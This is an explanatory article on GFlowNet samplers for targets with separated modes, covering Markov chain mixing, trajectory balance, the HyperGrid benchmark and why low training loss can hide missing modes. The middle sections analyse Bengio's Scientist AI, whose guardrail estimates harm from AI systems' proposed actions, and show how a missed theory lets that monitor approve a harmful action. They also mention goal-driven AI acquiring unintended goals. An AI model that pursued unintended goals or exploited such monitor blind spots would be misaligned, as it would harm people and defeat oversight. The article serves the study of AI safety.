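# GFlowNet samplers on target distributions with many separated modes

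## What is a GFlowNet, and what makes a target distribution rugged?

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds objects piece by piece and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its score. The objects may be molecules, graphs, strings of symbols or scientific hypotheses. Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues introduced the method in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021). They had drug discovery in mind, where chemists want to test many different promising molecules, not just the one with the best predicted score. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, has since proposed using GFlowNets to generate hypotheses in a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it.

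A GFlowNet that has learned its task returns an object with a score of 10 twice as often as an object with a score of 5, and it returns two objects with equal scores equally often, however different they are. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead trains a policy (a rule for choosing the next action) to collect as much reward as it can, and the policy tends to settle on one high-scoring answer. Sampling in proportion to score is hard when the high-scoring objects form many clusters separated by low-scoring ones.

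### Why a score is not a sample

Each finished object x has a non-negative score R(x), called its reward. The target distribution gives x the probability R(x)/Z, where Z, the partition function, is the sum of the rewards of all objects. In Bayesian statistics, the reward of a hypothesis is its prior probability times the likelihood of the data under it, so the target is the posterior, the distribution over hypotheses given the data. In their tutorial, Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) present GFlowNets as a way to sample from this posterior.

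Anyone who can compute R can compare two objects exactly, because R(x)/R(y) is the ratio of their probabilities and doesn't depend on Z. Drawing a sample is harder, and *Week 9*, a set of course notes on a textbook chapter by the physicist David MacKay, gives two reasons. The first is that Z is usually unknown, and computing it requires visiting every object; there are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits. The second is that even a known Z would only turn an object's score into a probability, without showing where the probable objects are. MacKay compares the problem to drawing water from a lake so that every litre has the same chance of being chosen, using a boat from which one can measure the depth at any point. If most of the water lies in a few narrow, deep canyons, a fair sample requires finding the canyons and knowing their volume relative to the rest of the lake.

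### How a Markov chain crosses between modes

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the standard way to sample when Z is unknown. The sampler holds one object at a time and repeatedly proposes small random changes to it. Under the Metropolis rule, it always accepts a change from x to y if y's reward is at least as high, and otherwise accepts it with probability R(y)/R(x). If it rejects the change, it stays at x and counts x again. The rule uses only ratios of rewards, so the sampler doesn't need Z. If each change is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, the share of time the sampler spends at each object x approaches R(x)/Z.

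The chain's mixing time is the number of steps it needs before the distribution of its position is close to the target, whatever the starting point. Mixing time depends on the target's shape, and it tends to be long when the target has several modes, which are regions of high probability with low probability between them.

The smallest example has four objects, the strings of two bits, with rewards R(00) = 9, R(01) = 1, R(10) = 1 and R(11) = 9. Z = 20, so 00 and 11 each have probability 0.45 and the two mixed strings each have probability 0.05. Suppose a Metropolis chain starts at 00 and proposes flipping one randomly chosen bit at each step. Either flip leads to a string with reward 1, so the chain accepts with probability 1/9 and takes nine steps on average to leave. From a mixed string it accepts any flip, and half of the flips lead back to 00. Getting from 00 to 11 therefore takes 20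 steps on average.

Crossing in 20 steps is manageable, but a harder example uses longer strings. The all-zeros and all-ones strings are still peaks with reward 9, and the reward is divided by 9 for each bit in which a string differs from the nearer peak. Since the reward depends only on the number of ones, one can calculate the average crossing time exactly.

| Length of string | Average steps from all zeros to all ones |
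|---|---|
| 2 bits | 20 |
| 4 bits | 107 |
| 10 bits | about 3,350 |
| 20 bits | about 720,000 |
| 40 bits | about 27 billion |

Each extra bit multiplies the crossing time by roughly 1.7. While the chain is near the all-zeros string, each bit is 1 about a tenth of the time. The chain can cross only when half of the bits are 1 at once, which becomes exponentially rare as the string grows. Until then, its output gives little sign that half of the distribution is missing.

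In general, when a chain makes only local moves, its conductance (roughly, its chance per step of leaving the part of the space it is in) falls exponentially with the distance between modes, according to the review *MCMC for multi-modal distributions* (2025). *Metropolis Random Walks Escape Deep Basins Faster in Higher Dimensions* (2026) gives the mean time to climb out of a cubic basin of depth N in D dimensions as proportional to p^(−N)/N^(D−1), where p is the probability of accepting an outward move. Higher dimensions give the chain more directions in which to escape, but this reduces the time only by a power of N, while the time grows exponentially with depth.

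These figures are for plain local chains, and statisticians have better ones. Parallel tempering runs several copies of the chain on flattened versions of the target, where the barriers are lower, and swaps states between the copies. *Rapid convergence of tempering chains to multimodal Gibbs measures* (2026) proves that this works quickly for a class of targets with separated modes. No such method works quickly on every target, though. Suppose that one string out of 2^n holds half of the total reward and all the others have equal reward. Any method that learns about R only by evaluating it will, on average, try about half of the strings before finding that one. *Sampling from multi-modal distributions with polynomial query complexity in fixed dimension* (2025) cites proven lower bounds on the work needed to sample multimodal targets, which are also exponential in the dimension. So any sampler,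 whether a GFlowNet or a Markov chain, can do well on a hard target only if the reward has some regularity to exploit.

A plain MCMC chain may score millions of objects, but it uses each one only to choose its next step, so it does not learn any pattern in where the modes lie. An amortized sampler instead trains a network, which takes a lot of compute, and then draws each sample with little. *The GFlowNets and Amortized Marginalization Tutorial* argues that the objects already scored carry information about where other modes may lie, and that a learning system can learn from them if the modes follow a pattern.

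### Partial objects and flow

A GFlowNet starts from an empty object and adds one part at a time until the object is complete. The partial objects are the nodes of a graph, and each permitted addition is an arrow from one node to the next. Because the network never removes parts, no sequence of arrows leads back to where it began, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph. Several routes may lead to the same object. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Lego boat, which one can build by laying the same bricks in a huge number of orders. If every object has only one route, as with a string written from left to right, the graph is a tree.

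The forward policy, $P_F(s'|s)$, is the probability that the network moves from partial object s to partial object s'. The backward policy, $P_B(s|s')$, is a distribution over the partial objects that could have come just before s'.

What ties the two together is flow. Imagine water that enters at the empty object at a rate of Z and runs along the arrows, with each finished object x draining off exactly R(x). The flow F(s) is the amount that passes through s, and whatever enters a node on the way also leaves it. The two policies are then proportions of the flow:

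$$P_F(s'|s)=\frac{F(s\to s')}{F(s)},\qquad P_B(s|s')=\frac{F(s\to s')}{F(s')}.$$

Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues proved that this forward policy samples the target correctly. Every construction starts at the empty object, whose flow is Z, so the policy visits it with probability Z/Z = 1. If the policy visits each node s that has an arrow into a later node s' with probability F(s)/Z, then it travels along the arrow from s to s' with probability F(s)/Z times F(s→s')/F(s), which is F(s→s')/Z. Adding these probabilities over all the arrows into s' gives F(s')/Z, the probability of visiting s'. Repeating this step from node to node shows that the policy reaches each finished object x, whose flow is R(x), with probability R(x)/Z.

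In the two-bit example, written from left to right, the flow through the partial string 0 is R(00) + R(01) = 10, and the flow through 1 is also 10. The network should therefore choose the first bit with equal probability and repeat it as the second bit with probability 0.9. It then reaches 00 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which matches the target. Each sample starts from the empty string, and the network chooses between the modes at the first bit, so it never has to cross the barrier between them. On the 40-bit target, a correct network would need 40 steps per sample, while the Metropolis chain needs billions to cross once. But the network needs the correct flows. In a tree, the flow through a partial object is the summed reward of all its completions, and on a hard target that sum can be as hard to compute as Z.

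If a policy weighs each choice by the sum of the rewards at the end of every continuation, it counts an object's reward once for each route to it, and so produces x with probability proportional to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of routes to x. For example, three different bricks can be laid in six orders and two bricks in two, so at equal reward the policy would produce the three-brick object three times as often as the two-brick one. For molecules, this error grows exponentially with size. The backward policy removes the error by dividing an object's reward among its routes, so each of the six orders gets a sixth of the reward if the policy treats them equally.

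### Trajectory balance

Nobody knows the flows in advance, so training has to find them. The loss in the 2021 paper, flow matching, penalised any difference between what enters a node and what leaves it. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, argued that this passes information along too slowly. When the network comes upon a new high-reward object at the end of a long construction, the correction has to travel back towards the first step one node at a time, over many updates. They proposed to compare whole construction paths instead. For a path from the empty object $s_0$ to a finished object $s_n = x$, correct flows satisfy

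$$Z\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_F(s_t|s_{t-1})=R(x)\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_B(s_{t-1}|s_t).$$

The left side is the amount of flow that the forward policy sends down the path, and the right side is the share of x's reward that the backward policy assigns to it. Training starts from a guess at Z and at the policies and reduces the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides:

$$L_{TB}=\left(\log\frac{Z\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_F(s_t|s_{t-1})}{R(x)\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_B(s_{t-1}|s_t)}\right)^2.$$

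The loss uses logarithms because rewards and path probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, and the largest flows would dominate a plain difference. In the two-bit example, a network might already have Z = 20 but still choose each bit with probability 0.5. The backward policy is always 1 in a tree, so on the path to 00 the left side is 20 × 0.25 = 5 and the right side is 9, a loss of about 0.35. On the path to 01, the sides are 5 and 1, a loss of about 2.6. Updates make the network more likely to repeat the first bit and less likely to switch, until 20 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 9 and 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 and both losses are zero. Whitammer and colleagues proved that zero loss on every path guarantees correct sampling. The network learns Z as a parameter along with the policies.

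Two related losses differ in how much of a path they compare. Detailed balance, which *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) introduced, requires that $F(s)P_F(s'|s)=F(s')P_B(s|s')$ for each single step. Subtrajectory balance, from *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability* (Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues, 2023), compares segments of any length to balance the noisy updates of whole-path losses against the slow propagation of reward information in single-step losses.

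### The choice of training paths

The balance equation has to hold on every path, but training can test it only on the paths it samples. The behaviour policy is the process that chooses those paths. *GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (2022) calls training on-policy if the paths come from the current forward policy and off-policy if they come from anywhere else. An off-policy source may be a more random version of the forward policy, or the backward policy taking known objects apart. In their molecule experiments, Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues followed the network's own choice of step with probability 0.95 and otherwise picked a permitted step at random.

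A GFlowNet can learn from another process's samples without reweighting them. Many other methods have to reweight such samples to correct for their origin, and the weights can make the updates very noisy. A GFlowNet can avoid this because a correct sampler has zero loss on every path, so it minimises the average loss under any mixture of paths. If the mixture gives every path a nonzero probability and the network is flexible enough to represent a correct sampler, only correct samplers reach that minimum.

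The "some chance" condition is weak in theory, but in practice the choice of training paths makes a large difference. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues trained networks on fixed sets of paths across a 30 by 30 grid. One set came from random steps starting at a corner, which reach distant cells unevenly. For the other, they chose end cells uniformly and traced random routes back to the start. The network trained on the second set matched the target much better. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has since made the condition quantitative. Its bound on the sampling error is proportional to the square root of the average loss, multiplied by a factor that grows when the training paths neglect places where the forward and backward flows disagree. If training omits such a place entirely, the factor is infinite, so a small loss no longer guarantees a small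 sampling error.

GFlowNets move the difficulty of handling separated modes from sampling to training. Yoshua Bengio writes in *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference* that a GFlowNet does not suffer from slow mixing between modes, but it needs an exploratory training policy to discover them.

### HyperGrid, the standard test

A target is rugged when it has many modes and the regions of low probability between them are wide or deep. The 2021 paper also supplied the test on which most later work measures itself, now usually called HyperGrid, and an experimenter can set its ruggedness by hand. The objects are the cells of a grid with n dimensions and H cells along each side. The network starts in the corner where all coordinates are 0, and at each step it either raises one coordinate by 1 or stops. In the form that Whitammer and colleagues give, the reward is

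$$R(x)=R_0+0.5\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[0.25<\left|\tfrac{x_i}{H-1}-0.5\right|\le 0.5\right]+2\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[0.3<\left|\tfrac{x_i}{H-1}-0.5\right|<0.4\right],$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if its condition holds and as 0 if it does not. Every cell earns the small amount $R_0$. Cells near a corner, with all of their coordinates in the outer quarters of the range, earn 0.5 more, and a few cells inside these plateaus earn a further 2. The number of modes is 2^n, one near each corner.

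The usual small version has four dimensions and eight cells per side, for 4,096 cells in total. Of these, 16 are peaks, another 240 belong to the plateaus, and the remaining 3,840 form the trough. Lowering $R_0$ deepens the trough, so a Metropolis chain on a plateau is less likely to accept a step into it. The acceptance probability is 1/6 when $R_0$ = 0.1 and 1/501 when $R_0$ = 0.001.

The trough is a different kind of obstacle for a GFlowNet. An untrained network that gives each of its five options (raising one of four coordinates, or stopping) the same probability ends on the peak nearest the start about once in 130 attempts, and on the peak in the opposite corner about once in 129,000. Training provides no signal for visiting the far side more often until the network has seen rewards there or inferred them from the near side.

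A computer can calculate Z and every target probability on this grid, which allows an exact comparison. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues ran it with $R_0$ at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The GFlowNet reached a low error and found every mode in all three cases. A Metropolis–Hastings chain needed exponentially more samples for the same accuracy, and as $R_0$ fell it took much longer to visit each mode even once. Proximal Policy Optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also found all the modes, but more slowly and only with an unusually large bonus for random behaviour. Soft Actor-Critic, another such algorithm, found at most 10 of the 16 modes. The grid is easy for neural networks to learn, though, because its corners are alike and the network receives each coordinate separately, so what it learns about one corner carries over to the others. Whitammer and colleagues called the task easier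 than the others they studied.

The molecule experiments in the 2021 paper had up to 10^16 possible states, too many to compute Z. The GFlowNet found more than 1,500 distinct molecular frameworks above a high reward threshold, while a specialised MCMC method found fewer than 100. Although the GFlowNet found many modes, its learned probabilities followed the rewards only loosely, so it did not give each mode its correct share. On logarithmic scales, a perfect fit has a slope of 1, but the fitted slope was 0.58 because the network underestimated high rewards.

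*Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger HyperGrid, with the original corner reward in ten dimensions and ten cells per side, which gives ten billion cells and 1,024 modes. It also adds harder rewards, including one where a parity rule on the binary digits of the coordinates determines where the modes lie, and no slope in the reward leads from one mode towards another.

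## Why was this sampler proposed for a Scientist AI, and what would a missed mode cost?

If a GFlowNet misses a corner of HyperGrid, the experimenter loses some accuracy. But Yoshua Bengio proposes using GFlowNets to sample theories about the world, where a missed theory could lead a safety check to approve a dangerous action.

### The proposal of February 2025

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that AI systems trained to pursue goals may end up with goals nobody intended. As an alternative, they propose the Scientist AI, which would explain observations and assign probabilities to answers. One of its jobs would be acting as a guardrail on other AI systems. When one of them proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate exceeds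 a threshold.

The Scientist AI would have two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories, each a set of statements about the world and the causal links between them. It should generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability. The prior shrinks exponentially with the number of bits it takes to write a theory down, so a theory that needs ten more bits than another starts out 1,024 times less probable. The longer theory reaches the same posterior probability only if it makes the observed data 1,024 times more probable than the shorter one does.

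The inference machine answers questions by averaging over theories. To find the probability that an action causes harm, it would ideally multiply the probability of harm under each theory by that theory's posterior probability, then add up the results. Nobody can list every theory, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the sum, using data generated from theories sampled from the world model. Any theory the world model never generates would be missing from that training data.

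The Scientist AI proposal names GFlowNets as one way to train both networks, and diffusion models as another. The appeal of GFlowNets is that when several theories fit the data equally well, a GFlowNet has to give each its correct share of probability, while an ordinary training objective lets a network put all its confidence in one. According to the proposal, researchers have so far tried these methods only on theories that fall within a single domain and are short enough for a network much smaller than the leading AI models to generate.

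### Why a network and not a Markov chain

Bengio and colleagues use wet grass to illustrate the computational problem. Estimating how likely the grass is to be wet if it is raining is fairly easy. Estimating how likely it is to be raining if the grass is wet requires considering everything else that might have wetted it, including snow and a sprinkler, in every combination. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts the question leaves unspecified.

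The Scientist AI proposal rejects MCMC as its sampler mainly because MCMC has trouble moving between modes. An amortized network also needs little compute per query, which matters for a guardrail that has to check every action another system proposes. The network may also generalize to combinations of facts that were absent from its training data.

Their other argument is that, as computing power grows, a larger network trained for longer should keep getting closer to the correct probabilities, because the target is mathematically fixed and a computer can generate and score any number of theories as training data. This is an advantage over imitating a limited stock of human answers. It is less of an advantage over MCMC, which also converges on the target if it runs for long enough. Both guarantees leave open how much computation is needed, which for a rugged target may be more than anyone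 has.

### What a missed theory does to a harm estimate

Suppose an AI system proposes adding a new compound to a reservoir. Two theories explain the existing data equally well and are equally simple, so each has a posterior probability of 0.5. Under the toxic theory, the compound breaks down into a poison and the probability of harm is 0.2. Under the inert theory, nothing happens to it and the probability of harm is 0.001. The correct estimate is

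$$0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.001=0.1005.$$

A guardrail that blocks any action with an estimated harm above 0.01 should block this one by a wide margin. But if the sampler has missed the toxic theory, the estimate is 0.001 and the guardrail allows the action. Nothing in the output looks wrong, because 0.001 is correct under the only theory the sampler produces.

The table gives the estimate for other shares that a faulty sampler might assign to the toxic theory.

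| Share of samples from the toxic theory | Estimated probability of harm | Decision at a threshold of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 0.1005 | Block |
| 10% | 0.0209 | Block |
| 5% | 0.0110 | Block |
| 4% | 0.0090 | Allow |
| 0% | 0.0010 | Allow |

The sampler can underweight the toxic theory by a factor of eleven and the guardrail still makes the right decision. Rough proportions are therefore good enough here, provided that no dangerous theory's share drops close to zero. There is less room for error when the dangerous theory's correct share is small. If the toxic theory's correct share were 5%, the guardrail should still block the action, but it would let the action through if the sampler gave the theory 4%.

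Even a perfect sampler can miss a theory by chance if the system draws too few samples. Ten draws would all come from the inert theory about once in 1,000 attempts. If the toxic theory had a share of 5%, the system would need 59 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it. Drawing more samples solves this problem with little extra computation. It doesn't help much if training has left the toxic theory with a share of one in a million, because the system would then need about 700,000 draws for a 50% chance of seeing it.

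A missed theory would also affect the choice of experiments. Bengio and colleagues propose another GFlowNet that suggests experiments, favouring those expected to reveal the most about which theory is right. The system estimates how much an experiment would reveal by sampling theories from its posterior and simulating the results. A laboratory test that separated the toxic theory from the inert one with certainty would be worth one bit of information. But if every sampled theory is the inert one, no result can change the balance between theories, so the test's estimated value is zero. The system would therefore not favour the experiment that could expose the omission.

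### The exploration challenge

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call it the exploration challenge. Until the network samples a good theory, it may give that whole region of theories too little probability. They compare training to a visually impaired person trying to find all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. The searcher can use the mountains already found to infer where others might be, or can get lucky, but there is "never any guarantee" of finding them all without visiting every spot.

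Their remedy is to give the system every theory that human scientists have proposed and have it score each one. This would work well if somebody had published the toxic theory. That theory would score as highly as the inert theory, and training could include the construction paths that lead to it, because a GFlowNet can learn from paths it did not sample itself. They point out that any theory still missing would at least be one that no scientist had thought of.

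That leaves out the new theories a Scientist AI is supposed to discover. Human theories also tend to cover one mechanism at a time, while the harm from an action may depend on several. For example, thirty open questions with two possible answers each have about a billion combinations of answers, and the scientific literature could discuss all sixty answers but very few of the combinations.

A theory can also be underweighted before any sampling takes place. To score a theory, the system needs to know how probable the theory makes the data, and Bengio and colleagues expect that the inference machine will often have to estimate this. The estimate tends to be too low when the theory's consequences take a lot of computation to work out. The researchers see a benefit in this, because it favours theories that are practical to use. Chemists, for example, reason about molecules with approximate rules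 because the equations of quantum physics take too much computation to solve for large ones. But if a hazard only shows up after a long calculation, the theory that predicts it would receive too low a reward, and a GFlowNet that matched its rewards perfectly would still underweight it.

### Can a wider safety margin cover a missing theory?

The 2025 proposal also includes confidence intervals around the estimated probabilities, and the guardrail would use a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. Bengio and colleagues offer this as a remedy for what they call the exploitation challenge, in which the network has found a mode but has its details slightly wrong. They don't claim that it deals with modes the network has never found. Whether it could is still an important question, because a guardrail has few other defences once training is over.

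The most obvious interval, computed from the spread of the samples, describes the sampler, but the guardrail needs one that describes the posterior. If the system draws 1,000 theories and all of them give a harm probability of 0.001, the interval has zero width. We can then say with 95% confidence that the sampler produces theories with a different harm probability less than 0.3% of the time, but those theories could still hold a larger share of the posterior.

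A better method is to train a second network to predict the errors of the first. Some methods of this sort assign more uncertainty to inputs unlike those in the training data, so an error predictor might well flag the toxic theory if it received that theory as input. But the guardrail starts from a proposed action and considers only the theories that the sampler supplies, so the error predictor doesn't check any theory that the sampler misses.

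One could instead measure how often samplers miss important theories on small problems, where a computer can list every theory, and add an allowance for missed theories to every harm estimate. Suppose there is a probability m that the sampler has missed a theory as probable as the inert one, with a harm of 0.2. The estimate becomes 0.001 + 0.0995m, which crosses the threshold when m is above about 9%. If samplers missed theories that often, the allowance would block the reservoir plan, but it would also block every other action with an estimated harm of 0.001, including the harmless ones, because it is the same for every action. This method also assumes that samplers miss theories about as often on large problems as on small ones, which is doubtful.

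An error estimate can't account for an unvisited mode unless the estimator has learned a pattern that predicts it. A blanket allowance for missed modes can make the guardrail more cautious, but it also blocks useful actions.

### The Predictor and Explainer of 2026

The design has since changed. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a version under development at LawZero, where Bengio's team is working on the system. A generator explores hypotheses and a separate estimator judges how probable they are. When two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system "averages across both possibilities". They compare the arrangement to proof systems in which a trustworthy verifier checks the work of an untrusted prover. The comparison is reassuring about false hypotheses, which the estimator can reject, but less so about missing ones, because the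 estimator can't assess a hypothesis that the generator never proposes.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) works this out in detail, under new names. The estimator is now the Predictor, a network that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. A second component, the Explainer, is "a learned amortized proposal model" that suggests which latent statements (those whose truth nobody has observed directly) to consider. The Predictor can answer a question directly or with the Explainer's help. With the Explainer, the system gets a small set of proposed latent statements and draws their truth values from the Predictor's probabilities, and the Predictor then answers the question given those values. The system repeats this several times and averages the answers.

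The guardrail has also changed. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates it with a user who asks whether a procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55%. Before releasing that number, the system estimates a 30% probability that releasing it would lead to harm, and compares this with the probability of harm if it gives no answer. The difference is too large, so the system withholds the prediction.

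In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds. In the reservoir example, suppose the probability of harm without the compound is 0.001 under both theories. The compound multiplies the odds of harm by about 112, an increase of 4.7 in log-odds. If the sampler misses the toxic theory, the estimated increase is zero, so the plan passes at any threshold above zero.

### What the new design takes away from the sampler

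In the 2025 design, a theory's weight in the average depends on how often the world model generates it. The 2026 design takes the weighting away from the sampler. The Explainer only proposes the statement "the toxic theory is true", and the Predictor supplies its probability along with the probability of harm in each case. If T stands for that statement and H for harm, the calculation is

$$P(H)=P(T)\,P(H\mid T)+P(\text{not }T)\,P(H\mid \text{not }T)=0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.001.$$

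If the Explainer proposed T ten times as often as it should, T would not become more probable. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe the Explainer as a way to make computation more efficient and deny that it is an independent source of truth.

The equation holds for any statement T, relevant or not, so with a perfect Predictor the Explainer's proposals would not matter. The Predictor would give 0.1005 even when queried directly. The Explainer is useful because a real Predictor is imperfect. It might give 0.001 when queried directly about the reservoir, yet give sound estimates of whether the compound breaks down and whether the product is poisonous. A good Explainer proposes those smaller questions. If they are left out, the system falls back on the Predictor's direct estimate.

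This is still better than a sampler that has missed a mode. If a GFlowNet has found only the inert theory, it assigns that theory a probability of 1. A Predictor asked whether the inert theory is true can assign it a probability of 0.5, leaving the other half for explanations that nobody has named yet. A human expert who suspects that the compound breaks down can also ask the Predictor about that, regardless of what the Explainer proposed.

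But the Predictor must first learn these answers, and the Explainer affects what it learns. During training, the Explainer proposes latent statements, the Predictor assigns them probabilities, and the resulting updates teach the Predictor about things the data do not show directly. If the Explainer never proposes that the compound breaks down, or anything closely related, the Predictor is not trained on the idea directly and must infer its probability from what it has learned elsewhere. A gap in the Explainer during training can therefore cause a gap in the Predictor, which is supposed to check the Explainer.

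One requirement limits this: when a query involves a source that asserts a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its latent statements. For example, if the training data include a chemist's statement that the compound breaks down, the Predictor has to assign a probability to the breakdown as well as to the chemist's having written about it. This rule makes the earlier remedy of starting from human theories part of the training procedure. It has the same limit as that remedy, because it does not require the Explainer to propose anything that no source has asserted.

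### Does the 2026 design still use a GFlowNet?

Bengio and colleagues do not commit to a GFlowNet sampler in the 2026 paper. They require only a training objective for the Predictor whose single best solution is the Bayesian posterior, and many objectives could meet that requirement. They specify no loss for the Explainer. GFlowNets appear only in citations of earlier work on sampling chains of thought and on causal graphs. Evidence about GFlowNets therefore applies to the current design only to the extent that its builders use one or use something with the same weakness. Other learned proposal models probably share the weakness, because any such model has to discover which proposals are worth making.

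Bengio and colleagues also do not show that the Predictor will find every important theory. Their argument that it will be accurate assumes that, with enough training, it comes close to the posterior on nearly all the queries it will receive in use. They note that after any finite amount of training, it may still be overconfident on rare queries. For decisions with a threshold, they recommend a margin as large as the Predictor's likely error. If that error is at most 0.005 on 99% of queries, a threshold of 0.01 becomes a working threshold of 0.005. The mistaken estimate of 0.001 for the reservoir query still passes, because that query is in the other 1% and the error on it is almost 0.1. Every other query whose answer depends on the toxic theory may also be in that 1%, so one missed theory can produce many errors in the same direction.

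The paper's safety theorem concerns Predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way. It doesn't cover harm from uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The tasks Bengio and colleagues leave for future work include efficiently approximating the posterior with calibrated uncertainty and estimating the error in the guardrail's risk estimates.

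## Why can training look finished while whole modes are missing?

When the target has separated modes, the training loss can fall close to zero and stop changing even though the sampler almost never produces samples from half of the distribution. A low, stable loss is therefore an unreliable sign that the sampler has learned its target, even if it is the natural one to look for.

### A small loss with half the target missing

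Whitammer and colleagues proved a guarantee for trajectory balance that requires zero loss on every construction path, but training computes the loss only on the paths it draws. Younis and colleagues point out that a sampler can badly violate the balance equation on undiscovered modes while the measured loss looks converged.

In the two-bit target, strings that start with 1 hold half of the total reward of 20. Suppose a sampler starts with 1 once in a million attempts, chooses the second bit correctly by repeating the first with probability 0.9, and has learned Z = 10. On the path to 00, the forward side of the balance equation is 10 × 0.999999 × 0.9, almost exactly the reward of 9. On the path to 11, it is 10 × 0.000001 × 0.9, which is a million times too small, and the loss on that path is (log 10⁻⁶)², or about 191.

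| First bit | Loss on each path | Share of paths, on-policy | Share of paths, sampled uniformly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 10⁻¹² | 99.9999% | 50% |
| 1 | about 191 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| Average loss | | about 0.0002 | about 95 |

Both columns describe the same sampler with the same errors, and differ only in the choice of paths. After 100,000 on-policy paths, there is a 90% chance that training has drawn no strings starting with 1. In that case, the measured loss would be about 10⁻¹², far below 0.0002.

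The learned Z doesn't reveal the missing modes either, because 10 is the correct total reward for the strings the sampler produces. *Boosted GFlowNets* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that if the average on-policy loss is exactly zero, the flow matches the reward of every object the sampler can produce and is zero for every other object.

In this example, the coverage factor in the error bound from Hu and colleagues is about 500,000. The bound allows an error of up to 9.8, on a scale where a perfect sampler scores zero, and the true error is 6.9. The example is consistent with the theory, because a loss of 0.0002 doesn't guarantee a small error when coverage is this poor.

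The average loss can even improve as the sampler gets worse. If the sampler started with 1 only once in ten million attempts, the loss on those paths would rise to 260, but training would draw them a tenth as often, and the average would fall to about 0.00003. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita, 2026) distinguishes lowering the average by correcting errors on the paths drawn from lowering it by drawing fewer of the paths that have errors. Standard training uses only the first method, because each update treats the current distribution of paths as fixed. The updates aren't aimed at avoiding paths with errors, but they may still correct those errors very slowly.

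### What on-policy training minimises

The reason for the slowness is a link between trajectory balance and an older measure of error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measures how far one distribution is from another, and it has two directions. Write P(τ) for the probability that the sampler takes path τ, and P*(τ) for the correct probability, which is the target probability of the finished object times the backward probability of the path. The reverse and forward divergences are

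$$D_{\text{rev}}=\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\frac{P(\tau)}{P^*(\tau)},\qquad D_{\text{fwd}}=\sum_\tau P^*(\tau)\log\frac{P^*(\tau)}{P(\tau)}.$$

The reverse and forward divergences are each zero only when the sampler's distribution over paths matches the target's. The reverse divergence averages over paths drawn from the sampler, so a path the sampler never takes adds nothing to it. The forward divergence averages over paths drawn from the target, and it grows without limit as the sampler's probability for any of those paths goes to zero.

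If a sampler misses a mode entirely and gets the rest of the target in the right proportions, its reverse divergence is −log(1 − m), where m is the mode's share of the target. That is 0.05 for a mode with a 5% share and 0.69 for a mode with a 50% share. In the two-bit example, the reverse divergence is 0.69 and the forward divergence is 6.2. Cutting the chance of starting with 1 from one in a million to one in a trillion leaves the reverse divergence at 0.69 but raises the forward divergence to 13.1.

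In their work on variational inference, Whitammer and colleagues proved that on-policy trajectory balance follows the reverse divergence. The average update it makes to the forward policy is the update that would reduce the reverse divergence, multiplied by two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P}\left[\nabla L_{TB}(\tau)\right]=2\,\nabla D_{\text{rev}}.$$

The proof starts from the gradient of the squared log-ratio on a single path, which is twice the log-ratio times the gradient of log P(τ). The gradient of log P(τ) averages to zero over the sampler's own paths because probabilities sum to one. Any constant in the log-ratio, including an error in log Z, therefore drops out of the average, leaving twice the gradient of the reverse divergence.

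Suppose training adjusts the log-odds that the two-bit sampler starts with 1. The gradient of the reverse divergence is about 0.000014, and the average trajectory balance gradient is about 0.000028. Both are tiny because the error in the neglected half is multiplied by the chance of drawing that half, which is one in a million. With a step size of 0.01 and no sampling noise, gradient descent would take roughly four million updates to raise the chance of starting with 1 to one in ten.

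Whitammer and colleagues also compared the two objectives on causal graphs, diagrams of which variables influence which others. They used up to five variables so that a computer could list all of the roughly 29,000 possible graphs and calculate the posterior exactly. They measured error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

| Variables | On-policy trajectory balance | Reverse divergence, on-policy |
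|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.123 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.277 | 0.306 |

The two stay close, and both get worse as the problem grows. With more exploratory training paths, trajectory balance had an error below 0.001 in all three cases.

The match with the reverse divergence covers only the forward policy, so training can depart from that divergence when the backward policy is also learned. The match also depends on the squared logarithm in the loss, and *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) constructs other losses whose on-policy gradients match other divergences. The forward divergence is hard to use instead because estimating it requires samples from the target or heavy reweighting. On a 128 by 128 HyperGrid, samplers trained on the forward divergence found all four modes sooner than the other samplers but reproduced the modes' flat tops poorly.

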